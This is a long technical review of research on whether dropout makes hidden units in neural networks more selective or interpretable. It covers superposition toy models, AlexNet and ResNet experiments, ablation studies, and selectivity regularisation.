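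Their explanation uses two rectified linear units and two training examples. Each unit's contributions to the output for the two examples form a pair of numbers, and the two pairs must add up to the correct outputs, say (3, 1). The units could contribute (3, 0) and (0, 1), with squares that add up to 10, or they could both contribute (1.5, 0.5), with squares that add up to 5. If part of one unit's contribution points away from (3, 1), the other unit has to cancel it, which adds to the penalty without improving the output. The solution with the smallest penalty therefore has both units' contributions pointing in the same direction.

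Zhang and Xu's experiments used starting weights for which condensation does not normally occur. In a network with 1,000 hidden units and a single input, the weights stayed close to their starting values without dropout but gathered around a few directions with it. In another experiment, the target function came from a network with one hidden unit, and the weights of all the units in the network trained with dropout ended up pointing in two directions. Training on very small batches of examples, which also adds noise, did not have this effect. Dropout also reduced the number of distinct directions among the input weights of ResNet-18, a much larger image classifier.

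Condensation would reduce the number of different units that people have to interpret. If 1,000 units point in five directions, five descriptions might cover them all. But it doesn't follow that those directions correspond to categories that people recognise, since they depend on the output the network has to produce. Zhang and Xu also note that condensation does not occur when the training set has only one example, and their proof covers only networks with one input and one hidden layer of rectified linear units.

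### Dropout in toy models of superposition

In all these examples, the network has at least as many units as features. Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to study the opposite case. It compresses a list of features x into a smaller number of hidden units and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is the rectified linear function, and Wᵀ applies the same weights in reverse. The hidden units have no activation function, so without dropout the layer has no privileged basis. Superposition appears when most features are absent most of the time.

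Two informal experiments added dropout to the hidden units of this model. One trained many models with two hidden units on equally important features, each present 20% of the time, and measured the direction of the most strongly represented feature in each model. Without dropout, every direction was equally common. At low dropout rates, the features did not line up with either unit, so both units represented them. At dropout rates above about 50%, the features lined up with the units. This alignment also appeared in models with more hidden units, but it was weak or absent when features were present more often.

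The calculation for two features and two units offers a partial explanation. At a dropout rate of 50%, a feature with its own unit comes out as either 2 or 0 when it should be 1, so the squared error is always 1. If the two units mix the features at 45 degrees, losing exactly one unit leaves the feature's own output correct at 1, and its average squared error falls to 0.5. But losing one unit also changes the absent feature's output from 0 to 1 or −1, depending on which unit is missing. This adds an average of 0.5, so the two codes have the same total error. Rectifying the output replaces the −1 with 0, which cuts the added error to 0.25 and the total to 0.75.

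Mixing therefore has a lower loss than separate units in this small case, which agrees with what happened at low dropout rates. But the calculation gives mixing the lower loss at every dropout rate, so it cannot explain why features line up with units above 50% dropout. The biases or the larger number of features may be responsible. The result is also the opposite of the one calculated with non-negative hidden activations. The effect of a nonlinearity depends on whether it applies to the hidden units or to the outputs.

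In the other experiment, features differed in importance. A model with two hidden units and no dropout arranged five sparse features in a regular pentagon. With dropout, at a rate that seems to have been 40%, it represented at most four features, in two opposite pairs aligned with the units. The alignment suggests that 50% is not a fixed boundary. A unit in such a model lines up with features but is not monosemantic, because its positive values represent one feature and its negative values another.

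In both experiments, dropout generally reduced superposition, with some exceptions. Low dropout sometimes increased it slightly, and when features were common and differed in importance, dropout led the model to represent some of the less important ones weakly. Models trained with 40% dropout also reconstructed their inputs less accurately, even after longer training. At 15%, both the loss of accuracy and the reduction in superposition were smaller. The loss of accuracy does not seem to fully explain the reduction in superposition, because a model trained without dropout to the same poor accuracy still had much more superposition.

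A similar trade-off appears in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025). Bereska and colleagues trained small networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on three tasks, each of which was to tell whether the number of 1s among four bits was odd or even. They then estimated how many units each network would need to represent its features without overlap. This number fell by up to half as the dropout rate rose from 0 to 90%, and it fell most in narrow networks. They suggest that each feature takes up several units under dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. They describe this finding as preliminary, but it resembles the loss of weak features in the linear model.

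Less superposition does not necessarily make units more readable. A network could represent few enough features to give each its own units and still spread every feature over all the units, as in the mixed code with a cost of 1. Bereska and colleagues make the same distinction and contrast their result with Marshall and Kirchner's argument that dropout makes units more polysemantic by forcing redundancy.

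Dropout is also not necessary for clean units. In a version of the toy model that gives individual units a special status without dropout, Elhage and colleagues found that every feature had its own unit when features were present at least half the time. More units became polysemantic as features became rarer. With dropout, by contrast, alignment appeared for rare features.

### Units that mix features by accident

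Units can also be polysemantic when a network has enough of them to represent each feature separately. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to the random starting weights. By chance, one unit may begin with the strongest association with two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes. If training then strengthens each feature's strongest association, that unit can end up representing both.

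With n features and m units, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of colliding by starting with the same favourite unit. In a toy model that receives one feature at a time, about half of these collisions persist, because the two features have opposite signs and neither activates the other's output. This gives roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic units. For 256 features, the estimate is 64 with 256 units and still four with 4,096, and experiments with this model agreed with it. The number would probably be lower if features often occurred together, because sharing a unit would then cause errors.

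The toy model needs some pressure that concentrates each feature on a single unit. One version penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Lecomte and colleagues report that "neural noise" can have the same effect, but that term covers more than dropout, so their result should not be taken as a finding about dropout. The type of noise matters. If training adds noise of a fixed size to every unit, a unit can reduce the noise's effect by having a larger activation and smaller outgoing weights. Dropout noise grows in proportion to the activation, so this does not help, but spreading the feature over more units does.

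The same caution applies to *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, by Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that training on random noise produces units that are rarely active and specialise in the features that vary most in the data. These units are closer to being readable than anything the linear model of dropout predicts, but the noise is of a different kind from dropout's.

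Dropout could still make accidental mixing more common by encouraging redundancy. If each feature occupies k units chosen at random from m, two features share k²/m units on average. Five copies of every feature would therefore produce 25 times as many overlaps as one copy, unless training separated them. Whether training separates them depends on how much the overlaps increase the loss, and the calculation with non-negative activations suggests that they do increase it when each feature has its own output.

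It is hard to tell from a polysemantic unit's responses which process produced it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such a unit may be a product of superposition, or may have combined features by accident in a layer with spare capacity. Training the same network from different starting weights could help distinguish the two cases, because accidental combinations should change from one run to the next.

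## Larger networks and other measures of the code

Nobody seems to have counted local codes at different dropout rates in a large network. Researchers who varied dropout in other settings mostly measured properties of a whole layer, such as how many units are active at once or how many independent patterns their activity contains. Some concluded that dropout makes codes more distributed, which appears to contradict the 2018 counts.

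### Sparser activity in small autoencoders

The earliest evidence comes from the 2014 paper on dropout. Srivastava and colleagues trained two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on pictures of handwritten digits. Each had a single hidden layer of 256 rectified linear units, and one used dropout at a rate of 50% in that layer. The two networks reconstructed new digits about equally well. The researchers then displayed what each hidden unit had learned as a small picture. Individual units in the network trained with dropout seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots, while those in the other network didn't seem to detect anything meaningful.

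Activity was also sparser with dropout. The average activation on a batch of test pictures was about 2.0 without dropout and 0.7 with it. This is weak evidence of sparsity, because rescaling a unit's weights can change its activation without changing what the network computes. The distribution of activations is better evidence. With dropout, it peaked sharply at zero and few units were highly active, while without dropout the main peak was well above zero.

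These units are readable only in the weakest sense, that someone can describe them. The researchers judged the pictures by eye, and a stroke detector is not a local code for a digit, since several digits contain the same stroke. Sparser activity also didn't always come with sharper features. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network that learns how probable different inputs are. Dropout again made activity sparser, but the units' features were coarser than the sharply defined strokes learned without it.

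In the same paper, a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 2,048 units had its lowest test error at dropout rates between about 20% and 60%. At a dropout rate of 90%, the test error was 2.7%, and the network also made more errors on its training pictures. Wider layers, which left more units active at each training step, reduced the test error at that rate to 1.7%. So the dropout rate at which Gale and colleagues found the most local codes harms generalisation on handwritten digits, at least in a network of ordinary width.

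### Ten versions of AlexNet

Prince, Fajardo and colleagues varied dropout in a much larger network. Their study, *Manipulating Dropout Reveals an Optimal Balance of Efficiency and Robustness* (2024), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They trained ten versions of AlexNet on ImageNet, with dropout rates from 0 to 90% in layers fc6 and fc7, and kept the rest of the training the same. All ten learned the task. Accuracy peaked at a dropout rate of 50%, and the ten networks were within about ten percentage points of one another. (An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the network's five best guesses.)

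To describe the code, the researchers recorded the activity of fc6 for 1,000 images with dropout switched off. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activity varies most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th direction, the list of variances is called the eigenspectrum, and it often falls roughly as a power law:

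λᵢ ∝ 1 / i^α

A larger α means more of the variance is in a few directions. With the 250 directions used in the study, the first ten would hold 48% of the variance if α were 1 and 94% if α were 2. Prince and colleagues found that α rose with dropout, so the code became lower-dimensional.

They interpret this as a shift from a sparse code to a more distributed one. When many units carry overlapping information, their activations are correlated, and a few directions are enough to describe them all. But duplicate units could also explain the correlation, since ten identical "bus" units are perfectly correlated and together add only one direction. The study reports no selectivity scores for single units, so it doesn't show whether the correlated units are copies that respond to one category or units that mix several. Measuring selectivity in these ten networks would be useful because neither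 of the earlier AlexNet studies had a version without dropout for comparison.

Prince and colleagues next removed random sets of fc6 units, up to 95% of the layer, and measured the remaining accuracy. Networks trained with more dropout tolerated the loss better, up to a dropout rate of about 70%. Networks trained at higher rates broke down when they lost many units. The improvement is unsurprising, because dropout trains a network to work with random units missing, but training at 90% didn't give the best protection even against this kind of damage.

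The network trained at 70% was also the most similar to the human brain on one measure. Eight people had viewed 515 photographs while a scanner recorded activity in their occipitotemporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. For every pair of photographs, the researchers calculated how much the brain's responses to the two differed, did the same for fc6, and then correlated the two sets of differences. α averaged 1.13 in the brain, which was also closest to its value in the 70% network. But functional MRI pools the activity of many neurons at each point, so the match doesn't show whether the neurons or the hidden units are selective.

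The exact figure of 70% is uncertain because the researchers trained only one network at each dropout rate, and their error bars for the removal test cover only the random choice of units. In the 2018 experiment, networks trained at the same rate differed greatly in their number of local codes.

### The argument that noise discourages clean units

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, give a reason to expect that dropout makes units less readable. They treat a layer as a communication channel that can carry an amount of information C. Dropout at rate D erases a share D of the units. If the code has no redundancy, every layer with dropout loses a share D of whatever information is left, so after N layers the amount remaining is

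C × (1 − D)^N

If the code is redundant, each layer can restore what the last round of dropout erased, and the amount that gets through stays near

C × (1 − D)

however many layers there are. At a dropout rate of 20% and with ten layers, 11% of the capacity survives without redundancy and 80% with it.

Marshall and Kirchner conclude that networks trained with moderate noise should spread each input over many units, and that this discourages monosemantic codes. In their illustration, a monosemantic code has one unit for each input, so losing the unit loses the input. But a monosemantic code can also be redundant if it contains several copies of each unit. Copying is a simple form of error correction, but it wastes space.

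A network that needs only a few features can use several identical units for each one, but a network that needs many does better with units that mix features, provided that the next layer can decode the mixture. Suppose a layer has 1,000 on-off units and a dropout rate of 50%. With seven identical units for each feature, the layer can represent 142 features, each of which goes missing less than 1% of the time. Marshall and Kirchner's formula gives a limit of 500 on-off features for the best possible code. The true limit is nearer 320, because the next layer receives the same signal from a dropped unit as from an inactive one, but that is still more than twice as many features as copying allows.

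The 2018 experiment had only ten classes, so even a modest layer had room for many copies per class. AlexNet has 1,000 classes and 4,096 units in fc6, or about four units per class. Dropout would remove all four 6% of the time at a rate of 50%, and 66% of the time at a rate of 90%. This is one possible reason AlexNet had no local codes in the layers that Gale and colleagues tested, and it suggests that heavier dropout wouldn't produce them.

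Marshall and Kirchner measured redundancy in an autoencoder whose first half was an image classifier, ResNet-18, trained on small colour photographs with dropout rates up to 80%. More dropout generally made the eigenspectrum fall faster. At 20% dropout, α was already close to 1, about its value in the visual cortex of mice and macaques. In the later layers, especially when dropout was high, the eigenspectrum departed from a power law and looked more like a step, with a group of strong directions followed by a steep drop. An error-correcting code should have this kind of eigenspectrum, because it uses only some of the patterns the units could form.

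Marshall and Kirchner also trained a very deep network to preserve information about its input under dropout. The information did not decay exponentially from layer to layer, so the network had learned some form of error correction. Together with the AlexNet study, this makes lower dimension the best-supported effect of dropout on larger networks. But Marshall and Kirchner did not count monosemantic units at any dropout rate. Their claim that noise discourages such units rests on the theoretical argument, which does not account for copies.

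### Counting effective features

Redundancy might be expected to increase superposition, since more units would take part in representing each feature. Bereska and colleagues, however, found fewer features in their parity networks as dropout rose. To count features without knowing in advance what they were, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each hidden layer. This second network has more units than the layer it studies and a penalty that keeps most of them inactive, so that ideally each of its units stands for one feature of the original network. They then calculated each feature's share of the total activation and, from the shares, the number of effective features F:

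pᵢ = activation of feature i / activation of all features

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is 2.6, because the weak features count for less. Dividing F by the number of hidden units gives a measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer holds more features than it has units.

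This measure counts a feature once, no matter how many units represent it. Ten copies of a unit always have the same activation, so the sparse autoencoder can describe them with a single feature. Redundancy can therefore increase, as Marshall and Kirchner expect, while the number of features falls because the copies use units that could have represented other features.

The evidence for this reconciliation is indirect, because Bereska and colleagues did not measure how many units each feature occupied. Accuracy also fell as dropout rose, so the networks may have lost useful features. The feature count seems sound for comparisons, since in toy models with known features, the sparse autoencoders' values correlated at 0.94 with those calculated directly from the weights. But the absolute number depends on the autoencoder's size and on how strongly its penalty suppresses activity, so an F of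 20 doesn't mean that someone could list 20 features.

### Four effects at once

More local units, sparser activity, lower dimension and fewer features can all occur together. The table below compares three codes for a layer of 100 on-off units in a network that sorts images into ten equally common classes. In the first code, ten units each respond to one class, and the other 90 each respond to a different detail that is present in half of all images, regardless of class. In the second, every class has ten identical units. In the third, each unit responds to a different set of five classes. The last column assumes that a sparse autoencoder finds every class and detail as a separate feature.

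| Code | Local units for classes | Average share of units active | Dimensions | Effective features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per class, 90 units for details | 10 | 46% | 99 | 95 |
| Ten copies of each class unit | 100 | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| Every unit mixes five classes | 0 | 50% | 9 | 10 |

(Ten classes need only nine dimensions because an image that belongs to none of the first nine must belong to the tenth.)

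If heavy dropout turned the first code into the second, an observer would find every effect described so far. The layer would also tolerate damage better, because removing half of the units at random removes a class's only unit half the time, but all ten copies less than once in a thousand times. However, the layer would no longer represent any of the 90 details.

The third code has the same dimension and number of features as the second, but none of its units represents a single class. The measurements of AlexNet, ResNet-18 and the parity networks are therefore consistent with dropout making units either cleaner or more mixed. Activity would distinguish these two codes, but it isn't reliable in general because a sparse code can also consist entirely of mixed units, so only a test of single units can show which effect dropout has.

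Marshall and Kirchner's claim that redundancy discourages monosemantic codes, if taken as a general rule, conflicts with the 2018 counts, in which the networks with the heaviest dropout had the most local codes. Both could hold for different networks if the outcome depends on how many features have to share a layer. No experiment has yet varied the dropout rate and the number of classes together to test this.

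Srivastava and colleagues expected units to remain different from one another under dropout, but the low dimension of the AlexNet codes and the many duplicates in the 2018 networks suggest that units become more alike, as the equalising penalty in the linear model would allow.

The findings on sparseness seem to disagree mostly because the papers define it differently. Dropout makes codes less sparse in the sense used by Prince and colleagues, who associate sparseness with high dimension and little redundancy, but sparser in the sense used by Srivastava and colleagues, who mean that few units are highly active. The findings would conflict only if AlexNet's units became active for more images as dropout increased.

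### Identifying units by their relations

Dropout can also make units easier to identify without making them more selective. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) studied output units that each stand for one digit by design, and asked whether someone could work out from the weights which unit stood for which digit. The question comes from the philosophy of consciousness, where some theories require a brain state to determine its own content without an outside interpreter.

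Lässig trained 1,000 small digit classifiers with 20% dropout and another 1,000 without it. For each network, Lässig recorded the similarity between the incoming weights of every pair of output units in a ten-by-ten table. To identify which digit each output unit represented in ten test networks, Lässig compared their tables with an average table from five networks whose digits were known, tried all 3,628,800 ways of assigning the digits, and chose the closest match. This method identified every unit correctly in the networks trained with dropout but only 38% of units in those trained without it, although both kinds of network classified digits about equally well.

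This method differs from reading single units because it depends on the pattern of relations among output units, which must be the same across training runs. A separate decoder identified 75% of units with dropout and 25% without, but it did much worse when it was given only one unit's similarities to the others instead of the whole table. Lässig suggests that dropout encourages distributed codes in the hidden layers, so that output units for similar digits have to use the same features. On that account, the output units become identifiable because digits share hidden units.

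The effect also depends on the layer. When Lässig decoded each input pixel's distance from the centre of the picture, the decoder explained 84% of the variation without dropout and only 70% with it. Lässig has no firm explanation for this reversal.

### Dropout in current language models

Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit, and developers generally train them without dropout. In a 2025 comparison of single-pass training, models trained without dropout were the most capable on every measure. Early dropout, which applies dropout only at the start of training, also gave worse results than no dropout. *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had proposed this method for networks that fit their training data poorly.

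Dropout is more useful when developers have too little text and must repeat it during training. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over the same three billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its average score on six tests was 46.8% without dropout and 51.3% with 10% dropout on the hidden units of its feed-forward layers. Stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small, raised the score to 50.0%. A diffusion language model, which learns to fill in randomly masked words, scored 48.1%.

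Researchers disagree about how much such methods can achieve. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that adding noise to inputs or parameters helps ordinary language models when data is scarce, but that diffusion models still do better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the reported gap to weak weight decay in the ordinary models. Strong weight decay cut the prediction error of an ordinary 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. A diffusion model had an error of 3.60 with standard weight decay and 3.48 with strong weight decay. Also training the ordinary models on randomly masked text reduced their error a little further.

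Several newer methods apply the idea of dropout to something other than individual hidden units. Xu and colleagues mask input tokens. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) also drops tokens, and reports better results than dropout on hidden units when a model trains repeatedly on mathematics or code. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) is about dropping whole layers to save computation. None of these methods gives single units the special status they have in ordinary dropout, so there is no particular reason to expect features to line up with units.

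Ordinary dropout is still used. In *STLM Engineering Report*, Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) found that it helps models with fewer than 100 million parameters when they overfit. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) tests dropout at several points in models with 400 million parameters, and adds it during further training of the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3.

However, the dropout rates that help language models are low. Gao and colleagues got good results with 10% and 30% dropout on the feed-forward units but found 50% too high. In the 2018 experiment, dropout at rates up to 50% barely changed the number of local codes.

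## Removing selective units and training against selectivity

Even if dropout produces more selective units, a network may not rely on them. Researchers can test this by removing units from a trained network and checking whether removing selective ones harms performance more. They can also train networks to have more or fewer selective units and compare their accuracy.

### Harm to the whole network

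Morcos and colleagues removed units from three networks: a small one trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories), and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. In the two networks trained on photographs, a unit was a whole feature map, meaning one filter's responses at every position in the picture. The researchers fixed the output of one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the error on test images rose. They chose zero because fixing units at their average activation did more damage.

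Removing selective units did little or no more harm than removing other units, which suggests that the networks did not depend mainly on selective units. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's mean index and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm. In ResNet-50, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing others. A unit's mutual information with the classes was also generally a poor predictor of this harm.

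Differences between layers may explain part of the negative correlation. Units in early layers are less selective, and removing them does more harm. Martin suggests the harm is greater because early units detect simple features, such as lines, that are needed to recognize many classes, and because early layers are narrower (64 units in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network and 512 in the last), so each unit is a larger share of its layer.

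Pooling the layers can then hide a positive relation. Suppose two early units have selectivity scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. Two late units have scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit lowers accuracy more, but the rank correlation between selectivity and lost accuracy across all four units is −0.6. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, though, because Morcos and colleagues still found a negative relation in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network, and none in the later ones, when they analysed each layer separately.

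### Networks that generalise and networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues also compared how well whole networks tolerate losing units. They removed randomly chosen units in increasing numbers, and networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy on their training images faster than networks trained on correct labels. The researchers then trained 200 networks on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the starting weights, data order and learning rate. The five that generalised best tolerated the removal of units better than the five that generalised worst. Among another 192 networks with varied training settings, this tolerance had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

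These comparisons measured how well a network tolerates the loss of random units, not how selective the units were. *Selectivity considered harmful* reports that the study found a network's generalisation to be uncorrelated or negatively correlated with its units' selectivity, but the published correlations are between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by removing it from one network.

The only evidence linking selectivity to differences among networks comes from batch normalisation. Networks trained with it tolerated ablation much better and had less selective units. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may harm performance. But batch normalisation changes many other things about training, so this comparison can't show that lower selectivity made the networks more robust.

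### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong place to look for the effect of a specialised unit. If all classes have the same number of test images, then

change in overall accuracy = (sum of the changes in each class) / (number of classes)

A 50-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by 5 points when there are ten classes, but by only 0.05 points when there are 1,000.

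They tested this on AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 types of scene. One unit in AlexNet's conv5 layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. These two classes account for about half of the overall loss. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. No single unit's removal in the convolutional layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

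Reporting only the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some class will do badly by chance. The ImageNet test set has 50 pictures per class, so five changed answers can shift a class's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Places has 200 per class, so chance matters less there. As a control, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units instead of single ones. This did less damage to the worst-hit class, so losing an arbitrary direction of activity doesn't fully explain the damage from removing single units.

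The more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to damage the worst-hit class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put the correlation at about 0.22. They accept that some highly selective units are critical for a class, but note that many others are unimportant. Barrett and Morcos had both worked on the original study.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class each unit's removal would hurt most. They trained a simple classifier on the selectivity scores of conv5 units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on two other copies. It predicted the right class for 38% of units. A random guess among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, although guesses could be right more often if the same classes are often hurt most. Selectivity therefore gives some information about a unit's role, but the classifier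 was wrong for most units.

### The most selective class and the worst-hit class

Martin tested more directly whether the class for which a unit is most selective is also the class whose classification worsens most when the unit is removed. The network had 704 units in five layers and classified 76% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The two classes matched for 19% of units when Martin measured selectivity by the mean index or maximum informedness, and for 16% with precision. With ten classes, about 10% would match by chance.

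Some of the mismatches were large. Removing one unit in the second layer cut the number of correctly classified deer by 77%, but the unit was most selective for horses by all three measures. The unit with the highest maximum informedness scored 0.72 for automobiles, yet removing it had no significant effect on any class. The unit with the highest precision matched its label better. Of the 100 images that activated it most, 97 were automobiles, and removing it reduced the number of correctly classified automobiles by 15% and the number of all correctly classified images by only 2%.

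Units were most selective in the last hidden layer, where removing one did the least damage. The worst-hit class there lost only about 1% on average. Across the network, removing the units that mattered most to a single class also tended to do the most damage overall (correlation 0.89), so these units were mostly general-purpose rather than specialized.

The size of the network may explain why these results differ from those of Zhou and colleagues. Martin's network had about 70 units per class. By Martin's count, AlexNet has 9,568 units, or about 26 per class for Places and fewer than ten per class for ImageNet. Martin suggests that units have to specialise when each class has fewer of them.

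Martin then tried to separate specialists from general-purpose units by calculating how much of the total loss fell on the worst-hit class. This share averaged 52% and tended to be higher for units that were more selective for that class (rank correlations of 0.21 to 0.33, depending on the selectivity measure). But the share is unreliable for units that matter little, because if removing a unit changes the answer for only one image, that image's class accounts for 100% of the loss.

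### Why redundancy hides a unit's role

Suppose five identical units each add 2 to a network's score for "bus", and the next-highest class has a score of 7. With all five units, "bus" wins by 10 to 7. With any one unit removed, "bus" still wins by 8 to 7, so an investigator who removes them one at a time will conclude that none of them matters. Removing two lowers the score for "bus" to 6, and the network chooses the other class.

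Dropout makes this problem worse. In a layer of 4,096 units with 50% dropout, about 2,048 are dropped at each training step, so removing one unit after training disturbs the network much less than dropout did. Single units may therefore seem less important as the dropout rate rises, even if the network depends just as much on the information they carry.

Removing a letter unit from Bowers's memory networks mainly affected words with that letter, but the size of the effect varied widely between units. Martin reports an average loss of 25% on words with the unit's letter and a loss of at most 2% on other words. Of the 33 units tested, two were essential for every word with their letter, and eight made no difference.

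Removing several units together reduces the problem. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to classification performance when the units come from different layers. But when they removed units cumulatively within one layer, selectivity correlated positively with performance in networks of rectified linear units.

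Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the effect of removing selective units depends on where they are in the network. They removed units from a trained ResNet-50, either in random order or starting with the most selective. Removing the selective units first did more damage than random removal in the last group of layers, but less in the earlier groups. Redundancy could explain why single-unit ablation missed the importance of selective units in the last layers. It's a less convincing explanation for the early layers, where removing many selective units still did less damage than random removal, unless other units could replace the selective ones.

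Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, argue that other units can replace selective ones. For each unit, they generated an image that activated it strongly while keeping the average activation of the rest of its layer low. They then measured the share of units in the layer that responded to the image more strongly than the target unit did. In a small CIFAR-10 network, this share was higher for more selective units, especially in the early layers. In VGG16, a larger network trained on ImageNet, they found no such relation.

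The count is also a doubtful measure of redundancy. It compares the raw activations of different units, so a unit with small activations and large outgoing weights will seem easy to replace even if no other unit carries the same information. A better test would be to remove the apparent substitutes along with the unit.

### Ablation in networks trained with dropout

Morcos and colleagues trained networks to recognize digits at dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, some with correct labels and some with random ones. Every network kept nearly all its training accuracy until the share of units removed reached its dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on random labels. The networks trained on correct labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates.

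Morcos and colleagues attribute the sudden deterioration to the network having too few copies of what it has memorised. A network can protect each piece of memorised information by storing it in several units, but dropout encourages only as many copies as the network needs to withstand the dropout rate used in training. At a dropout rate of 10%, two copies are both missing 1% of the time. If an investigator later removes half of the units, both are missing 25% of the time. The researchers conclude that dropout discourages memorisation but doesn't stop a network from relying on particular units once the share removed exceeds the dropout rate. They do not report selectivity scores for these networks.

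Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence about readable units. They trained a standard AlexNet and a version with 50% dropout added in conv5, which switched off whole feature maps. The dropout version's accuracy was 2% lower. Removing a single conv5 unit from it did much less damage to the worst-hit class than removing one from the standard network. Redundancy alone could explain the reduced damage, so this result doesn't show that the units had become less selective.

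But the number of interpretable units in conv5 also fell sharply. The researchers counted a unit as interpretable if the image regions that activated it overlapped enough with regions that people had labelled with one of 1,198 visual concepts. This measure does not involve ablation, so redundancy can't explain the result in the same way. If dropout had only produced more copies of clean units, the count should not have fallen.

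Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether dropout makes units more readable in a large network, and the result was the opposite. The result does not contradict Gale and colleagues' counts, because 50% dropout barely changed those counts and a unit can match a visual concept without being a local code. The comparison seems to involve only one network of each kind. In the layer before conv5, the damage to the worst-hit classes increased, so some specialised units may have moved to a layer without dropout.

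In every convolutional layer, batch normalisation also reduced the damage that removing one unit did to the class it affected most, with little change in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues say that finding a training method that improves both accuracy and the interpretability of single units is an open problem.

### Rewarding and penalising selectivity

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because a network trained under different conditions might have found another solution. *Selectivity considered harmful* addresses this by adding selectivity to the training loss:

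loss = classification error − α × average mean index

Leavitt and Morcos take the average within each layer and then across layers, so that wide layers don't dominate. They leave out the output layer because its units have to be selective. If α is negative, selective units increase the loss, so training discourages them, while a positive α encourages them. They trained 20 networks at each setting. The table shows the results of discouraging selectivity.

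| Network | Images | Usual average mean index | Reduced to | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.35 | 0.22 | up 2 points |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | no change |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | down about 2 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | down 0.5 points |
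| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | down about 1 point |

Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest setting. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from about 52% to 25% at α = 5. Part of the drop in ResNet-20 could have come from many units no longer responding to anything, but accuracy still fell with an activation function that prevents this.

A network could lower its mean index without becoming less selective. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 0.9 for buses and 0.1 for everything else, which gives an index of 0.8. If the unit's activation rises by 1 for every image, the means become 1.9 and 1.1 and the index falls to 0.27. The unit still separates buses from other images equally well, and the next layer can cancel the shift by changing its bias. But precision depends only on the order of the activations, so a uniform shift can't change it. Precision also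 fell when training penalised the mean index, which suggests the units did become less selective.

The selectivity might also have moved from single units to combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity. The most selectivity they could recover fell as the penalty increased, so the penalty did more than move selectivity into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable selectivity stayed about the same. Those layers may still have represented classes clearly, but in directions that did not line up with single units.

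The effects also depended on depth. Discouraging selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet-18's accuracy and made little difference to ResNet-20's. Discouraging it in only the last three layers raised ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point at a weak setting and lowered ResNet-20's. This fits the evidence from ResNet-50 that selective units matter more near the output.

These results show that image classifiers can work well with much less selectivity than they usually learn. They also give reason to be wary of rewarding a high mean index to make units readable. But a high index is a poor substitute for readability, and rewarding units for matching a wider range of features, such as edges or object parts, might have a different effect.

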